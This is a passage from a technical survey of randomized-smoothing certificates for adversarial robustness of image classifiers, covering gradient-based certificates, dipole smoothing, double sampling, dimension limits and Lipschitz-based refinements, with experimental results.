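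The theorem also shows that many 1/σ-Lipschitz functions cannot arise from smoothing, even though Φ⁻¹(p) is always 1/σ-Lipschitz for a smoothed classifier. For example, a 1/σ-Lipschitz function can have a slightly rounded peak of height Φ⁻¹(0.8), where its gradient is zero, and fall to zero little more than 0.84σ away. But if a smoothed classifier has p = 0.8 and zero gradient at a point, the decision boundary is at least 1.27σ from that point.

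### How far the negative result reaches

Levine and colleagues call their finding a negative result that can guide, or limit, research on higher-order certificates. Because the certificate is tight, no proof can get a larger ℓ2 radius from only the top-class probability and the gradient norm. This holds when the certificate only has to keep the top class's probability above 1/2, treating all other classes as one.

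Measuring the other classes separately can give a larger certificate. Applying the theorem to 1 − h turns its lower bound into an upper bound on how far each of these classes can rise. All of them must be checked, because a class below the runner-up can overtake it if its gradient is steeper. After a perturbation of 0.5σ, for example, a runner-up at 0.20 with zero gradient can reach at most 0.25, while a third class at 0.15 with the steepest possible gradient can reach 0.30. The resulting certificate is valid, but Levine and colleagues do not claim that it is tight, because there may be no single base classifier that produces the worst case for every class at once.

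The limit also applies only to ℓ2 perturbations. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, concurrently found the same ℓ2 certificate and examined the whole region where the prediction is safe. They call the ℓ2 certificate first-order because they number certificates by the highest derivative measured.

The standard certificate guarantees a ball around x. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that adding the gradient gives a convex region that extends furthest in the direction of the gradient and least in the opposite direction. The ℓ2 radius is the distance from x to the nearest edge of this region, so it doesn't reflect the larger distances certified in other directions. With p = 0.8 and a gradient of half the maximum magnitude, the region extends 1.01σ against the gradient and 1.67σ along it.

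When the gradient has its maximum norm for a given p, using it does not increase the ℓ2 radius, but it makes the certified region unbounded. Only a classifier whose decision boundary is a hyperplane can produce a gradient this large, so p and the gradient together identify the base classifier. Every point on the same side of the hyperplane as x is then certified, however far it is from x.

This matters for other measures of perturbation, such as the ℓ1 length, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values. Since the region is convex, an ℓ1 ball fits inside it if the ball's corners do, and each corner changes a single pixel value. In a typical image the gradient is spread over thousands of values, so it is nearly perpendicular to each of these changes, and the region can extend further in those directions than it does against the gradient. The same reasoning helps if an attacker can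 change only the red channel, because then only the red part of the gradient counts.

Mohapatra and colleagues tested this on the networks trained by Cohen and colleagues, with a failure probability of 0.001. They used 200,000 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 1,250,000 on ImageNet. On both datasets, certified accuracy rose clearly for ℓ1 and red-channel perturbations but only marginally for ℓ2. They report these gains only as curves. Most of the improvement was at small radii, and using more copies extended it to larger radii. For ℓ∞, which limits the largest change to any pixel value, they needed 4,000,000 copies per CIFAR-10 image to show a small gain.

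It is less clear how much these gains matter. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Higher-Order Certification For Randomized Smoothing* (2020), one reviewer called the ℓ1 improvement "somewhat limited" and noted that attacks confined to part of the input are uncommon in practice. Mohapatra and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing with uniform noise still certifies larger ℓ1 radii, but point out that it does poorly for ℓ2. Their method is therefore most useful when one model has to withstand several kinds of perturbation.

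The reviewer also found the lack of ℓ2 improvement unsurprising, because the standard bound is optimal. But that bound is optimal only when p is the only measurement. The slab explains why adding the gradient helps so little, but this explanation applies only to the gradient.

### All derivatives together

Mohapatra and colleagues also considered measuring every derivative of the smoothed classifier at x. For any base classifier, averaging over Gaussian noise produces a function whose Taylor series around x converges to the correct value at every point. Two smoothed classifiers with the same derivatives at x are therefore the same everywhere. The actual classifier is then the only candidate in the worst-case problem, so the certificate gives the exact region in which the top class's probability stays above 1/2.

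Several groups, including the four Maryland authors, had already shown that smoothing certificates based on p alone cannot give large ℓ∞ radii for high-dimensional images without losing accuracy. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that these limits cannot extend to certificates that use higher derivatives, and the NeurIPS meta-review credits their paper with overcoming the limits for certain norms. The experiments support a narrower claim, because they use no derivatives beyond the gradient and show only small ℓ∞ gains.

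Second derivatives would be enough to distinguish the ball from the slab in the CIFAR-10 example. At p = 0.8, the slab's smoothed value has a curvature of 0.45/σ² in one direction, while the ball's has a curvature of about 0.007/σ² in every direction. But the smoothed value has 4.7 million distinct second derivatives at a CIFAR-10 image, and a certificate that used them would need reliable bounds on the curvature in every direction.

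## Measuring the extra information: gradient estimates, dipole smoothing and a second noise distribution

Using the second-order certificate on a neural network requires estimating the length of the gradient from a finite number of noisy copies of the input. A shorter gradient gives a larger radius, so the certificate is safe only with an upper bound on the length. Levine and colleagues mistakenly write in one sentence that a lower bound is enough, but their theorem on the estimate gives an upper bound.

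### Why averaging the network's gradients fails

Backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, also computes the gradient of a network's score at any input. One could therefore average this gradient over the noisy copies. This does not work under hard voting, because a vote jumps between 0 and 1 and has no usable gradient.

Soft scores do have gradients, but an average of sampled gradients can miss rare places where the score is very steep. Levine and colleagues give the example of a score that climbs from 0 to 1 across a very thin boundary. If one component of its gradient equals 2N with probability 1/(2N) and is zero otherwise, the true average is 1, but N samples all return zero about 61% of the time. To rule this out, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the network's steepest possible slope. Computing that slope exactly is NP-hard, and the known upper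 bounds on it are typically very large. A network designed to have a small slope would avoid the problem, but then there would be little reason to use smoothing, whose main attraction is that it works with any network.

### Estimating the length from pairs of votes

The remaining option is the formula ∇p = E[ε h(x + ε)]/σ², which uses only the votes. Estimating each component separately is inefficient because the errors add up over all d components and each estimate may fail with probability at most α/d. Mohapatra and colleagues say that estimating the whole vector would take 10 billion samples for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet.

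The certificate only needs the length, so Levine and colleagues estimate its square directly. For two independent noise vectors ε and ε′,

‖∇p‖² = E[ (ε·ε′) h(x + ε) h(x + ε′) ] / σ⁴.

They draw n pairs of noisy copies, which takes N = 2n runs of the network. For each pair they record the dot product of the noise vectors if both copies vote for the top class, and zero otherwise. Their Theorem 2 states that, except with probability α, the true mean of this quantity exceeds the sample mean by less than

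**t = 4σ²√( d ln(1/α) / n ),**

provided that dn is at least 2 ln(1/α), which holds in any realistic case. Adding t to the sample mean, dividing by σ⁴ and taking the square root gives an upper bound on the gradient's length.

Estimation is difficult because the signal is tiny compared with the noise. For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072), the dot product of two noise vectors typically has a magnitude of around 55σ², while the mean to be estimated is at most 0.08σ² at p = 0.8.

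Suppose that p = 0.8 and that the true gradient and the sample mean are both zero. The upper bound on the gradient's length is then (2/σ)(d ln(1/α)/n)^(1/4). This bound is informative only when it is below 0.28/σ, the longest gradient possible at this p. With α = 0.0005, half of the usual 0.001 because p also needs a bound, reaching that threshold takes about 40,000 samples per input dimension. That is roughly 2 million samples for MNIST digits shrunk to 7×7 pixels, 120 million for CIFAR-10 and 6 billion for ImageNet.

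Progress beyond that point is slow because the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as many. With 100 million samples on 7×7 MNIST, the radius in this example reaches only 1.07σ, even if p is known exactly. The standard radius is 0.84σ, and knowing the gradient exactly would give 1.27σ.

Mohapatra and colleagues found an estimator that needs far fewer noisy copies. They split the copies into two halves, average the vote-weighted noise vectors within each half, and take the dot product of the two averages. This pairs every copy in one half with every copy in the other, so the main error term shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of copies instead of its square root. They also subtract 1/2 from every vote, which leaves the expected result unchanged and reduces its spread.

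The number of samples this estimator needs grows with √d instead of d, as Levine and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. In the same example, it becomes informative at about 4,500 samples for CIFAR-10 and 24,000 for ImageNet. With the 200,000 samples that Mohapatra and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the radius would be 1.18σ, again assuming p is known.

Sampling error is therefore not the main reason their ℓ2 gains were marginal, at least for images with p near 0.8. A more likely reason is that few images combined a moderate p with a short gradient. Sampling error matters more when p is high. At p = 0.99, the longest possible gradient is only 0.027/σ, and the estimator needs about 500,000 samples on CIFAR-10 to be useful.

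### Dipole smoothing

Levine and colleagues took a different way around the dependence on dimension. A short gradient is one sign that the failures lie on more than one side of x. Dipole smoothing looks for another by sampling the noise in opposite pairs, x + ε and x − ε, and measuring two quantities:

- C_S = E[h(x + ε)h(x − ε)], the share of pairs in which both copies vote for the top class.
- C_N = p − C_S, the share in which x + ε votes for the top class and x − ε does not.

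Theorem 3 of their paper states that after a perturbation of length R the smoothed value is at least

**Φ(Φ⁻¹(C_N) − R/σ) + Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + C_S)/2) − R/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − C_S)/2) − R/σ).**

The last two terms come from the pairs that agree on the top class. Their votes are symmetric about x, so although an attacker gains by placing votes behind x, each one has a mirror image in front. The worst symmetric arrangement is a slab centred on x. The first term comes from the unmatched votes, which in the worst case lie as far behind x as possible. A single base classifier can combine both arrangements, so C_S and C_N alone cannot certify a larger radius.

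With p = 0.8, the radius depends on how often failures face each other across x:

| Failures at p = 0.8 | C_S | C_N | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opposite each other | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.84σ |
| Independent of the opposite vote | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.90σ |
| Always opposite each other | 0.80 | 0 | 1.27σ |

The radius equals the standard one if no failures lie exactly opposite each other, and the second-order radius for a zero gradient if all of them do. The middle row shows how much smaller the radius can be with dipole smoothing than with exact knowledge of the gradient. If failures are scattered at random in all directions, the gradient is almost zero, and knowing it exactly would certify nearly 1.27σ. Dipole smoothing certifies only 0.90σ because few of those failures happen to lie exactly opposite one another.

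C_S and C_N are proportions of yes-or-no outcomes, so the error in estimating them does not depend on the dimension. However, N runs of the network yield only N/2 independent pairs, and the failure probability has to cover two bounds instead of one.

When every vote is correct, this loss is very small. With 100,000 runs, the largest certifiable radius falls by about 0.6%, the same as from halving α in the standard method. Halving the number of independent samples doubles the share of failures that could have gone unseen, but the slab splits those failures between two sides.

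### What the experiments found

Levine and colleagues compared both methods with standard smoothing, using equal numbers of network runs and a failure probability of 0.001. They tested second-order smoothing only on small inputs. On 1,000 test images from 7×7 MNIST, with σ = 0.25, they saw no significant gains before N reached 10 million. This fits the calculation above, in which the estimate becomes informative at around 2 million. When they reduced the images further to ten principal components, 1 million samples were enough for a marginal gain.

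Dipole smoothing helped many of the MNIST images at smaller sample sizes. Levine and colleagues also tested it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used 500 images from each dataset with 100,000 samples, and 100 images from each with 1 million. The gains were modest, and clearer with 1 million samples. The paper reports them as histograms and curves, without averages.

Most of the benefit went to images with small certified radii, as the theory predicts. For the same reason, the effect shrank at σ = 0.12, where less noise pushes p closer to 1. Images with large radii typically lost less than 1% of their radius. Levine and colleagues traced many apparently larger losses in one ImageNet experiment, with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, to rounding. Their code stored radii to three significant figures, so a drop of about 0.6% was recorded as a fall from 1.91 to 1.89, which is just over 1%.

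They end the paper by asking what other information about where the classes lie could improve certificates efficiently.

### The dimension barrier

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, written by the same four authors earlier in 2020, gives a strong reason to look for such information. It proves that standard certificates scale badly with the input dimension d for most ways of measuring a perturbation. The result covers a large class of noise distributions that treat every pixel value independently. For ℓp distance with p above 2 (here p is the exponent in the distance, not the vote share), the largest certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p).

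For ℓ∞ the rate is 1/√d, because changing each of d values by r moves the image a Euclidean distance of r√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For example, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by 2.3 brightness levels out of 255, but only by a third of a level in an ImageNet image.

*Completing the Picture* (2021) then proved similar results for ℓ2 with a much wider family of continuous noise distributions symmetric about the origin. The ℓ2 radius would have to grow with √d to keep the ℓ∞ radius constant as the image dimension d increases.

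### Votes under a second noise distribution

Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, 2022) showed that measuring one more vote share can produce this growth, under an assumption about the network. They measure the top class's share under the smoothing noise and again under a second distribution, such as the same noise cut off beyond distance T from x. The worst-case classifier must then match both shares.

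A second noise distribution can separate the ball from the slab, which p and the gradient did not distinguish at p = 0.8 on CIFAR-10. If the second distribution restricts the noise to the ball, the ball classifier votes for the top class on every copy, while the slab classifier still fails on about 20% of copies. A second vote share of 100% therefore rules out the slab.

Their assumption, called concentration, is that the base classifier makes essentially no errors within a ball around x that contains a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise. If it holds and the dimension is large enough, Theorem 2 of their paper guarantees a radius of at least

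**R ≥ 0.02σ√d.**

This corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ at any such dimension. A certificate based on the first share alone gives an ℓ2 radius that does not grow with d.

The proof also changes the smoothing noise. In high dimensions, the length of ordinary Gaussian noise is almost always close to σ√d. Li and colleagues use a generalized Gaussian with the same average squared length but much more variation in length. They prove that this change is necessary because no certification method using ordinary Gaussian noise could achieve growth proportional to √d from this assumption.

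To check whether real networks come close to concentration, they tested 89 ImageNet images that a network by Salman and colleagues classified correctly, trying 1,000 random directions at each perturbation length. For the vast majority of images, the share of correct votes stayed near 1 up to some length and then fell to almost 0. This supports an approximate version of the assumption, though no finite sample can show that there are no errors. The certificate for an individual image uses only the two measured shares, so it does not need the assumption.

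Sampling error is a bigger obstacle. Even if every vote under the second distribution is correct, the lower bound on the share of correct votes stays below 1, and in their simulations this quickly suppressed the growth with √d.

The practical gains are smaller but easy to see. Li and colleagues gave both methods 100,000 samples per image, with double sampling dividing them equally between the two distributions. The table shows certified accuracy on 1,000 test images per dataset, for networks trained on noisy images and with the best of three noise levels at each radius:

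| Dataset | Radius | One distribution | Two distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 88.4% | 89.8% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 18.9% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 13.7% | 18.7% |

Both columns use the generalized Gaussian. Double sampling did not raise the best certified accuracy of the time, since ordinary Gaussian noise with the best training methods and the standard certificate did about as well or slightly better. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training. Networks trained on generalized Gaussian noise showed less concentration, although the second distribution had roughly doubled the radius for a network trained on ordinary Gaussian noise.

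They also compared double sampling with gradient-based certificates, but only by reading the curves that Mohapatra and colleagues had published. On ImageNet, using the gradient brought small gains with 1.25 million samples per image, while double sampling brought visible gains with 100,000. The experiments used different noise and different networks, and the comparison leaves out dipole smoothing. It is still reasonable evidence that, for ℓ2 radii, samples are better used to estimate a second vote share than the gradient's length.

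In principle, a single extra distribution can determine the smoothed classifier's exact radius. Li and colleagues prove this for two classes when the second noise covers exactly the region where the base classifier outputs one of them, but nobody knows that region for a neural network. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) prove that, without knowing this region, votes under enough different noise distributions can approximate the exact guarantee as closely as desired. Their construction covers the space with a grid of small noise regions, whose number grows exponentially with the dimension.

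They also looked for images whose certificates could improve with a second noise distribution. For uniform noise in a ball, a certificate from one distribution can be optimal only if the top class's share of predictions falls as the ball grows. On CIFAR-10, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images when they increased the ball's radius by 0.05. This count includes any rise, however small, so it does not show how much larger the certificates could be. If the true shares barely changed, sampling error alone could produce a figure close to one half.

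### Using the smoothness of the network

All of these methods treat the base classifier as a black box. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a limit on how steep the classifier's scores can be. In the standard worst case, the score drops from 1 to 0 at a plane. If the network's score is L-Lipschitz, the drop must be a ramp at least 1/L wide, and smoothing a ramp gives a gentler slope than smoothing a step. The method needs soft voting because hard votes jump between 0 and 1.

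In their example, L = 4 and σ = 0.12, so the ramp is about 2σ wide. Near p = 1/2, this lowers the maximum slope of Φ⁻¹(p) from 8.3 to 7.0 and increases the radius by about 18%. The gain shrinks as p approaches 1, much like the gain from using the gradient.

L has to be a proven upper limit, but Delattre and colleagues estimate it by searching for steep places near the input, and such a search can miss the steepest one. They therefore describe their radii as approximations that help to explain why smoothed networks resist attacks better than their certificates guarantee. For a ResNet-110 trained with σ = 0.5, the search gave a slope of 19, while multiplying the bounds for each layer gave a limit of 9.7 billion, which is so large that the ramp is practically a step again.

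For LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, the two figures were 4.8 and 6. Using the proven limit of 6 at σ = 0.12 would still add about 8% to the radius near p = 1/2.

Delattre and colleagues also reduce the number of bounds needed to measure the runner-up class. Bounding all 1,000 ImageNet classes separately requires dividing the allowed failure probability by 1,000. They instead use a small initial sample to merge the unlikely classes into groups, which typically leaves three to five bounds to compute. On ImageNet, this kept most of the two-class formula's advantage at small radii and the runner-up formula's advantage at large radii.

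### Cheaper votes and adaptive noise

Much of the work in 2026 aims to estimate p with less computation instead of measuring anything beyond p. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the smoothed class probabilities, so that information from one input can be reused for the next. Lin and colleagues also try to reduce the computation spent on sampling, and they keep the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Zargarbashi and colleagues likewise use bounds that depend only on p and the size of the perturbation.

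Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use extra samples to choose the noise level σ. The σ that gives the largest radius varies widely between images, but a certificate is valid only if σ is constant throughout the certified region. They use one smoothed network to select σ and certify that the selection is constant within some radius, and a second to classify the image with that σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. Inference takes about 60% more computation. On CIFAR-10, at radii from 0.5 to 1.0, certified accuracy was 15.6% to 20.0% higher in relative terms than with earlier methods that adapt the noise to each image. Both stages still compute their radii from the top vote share alone.
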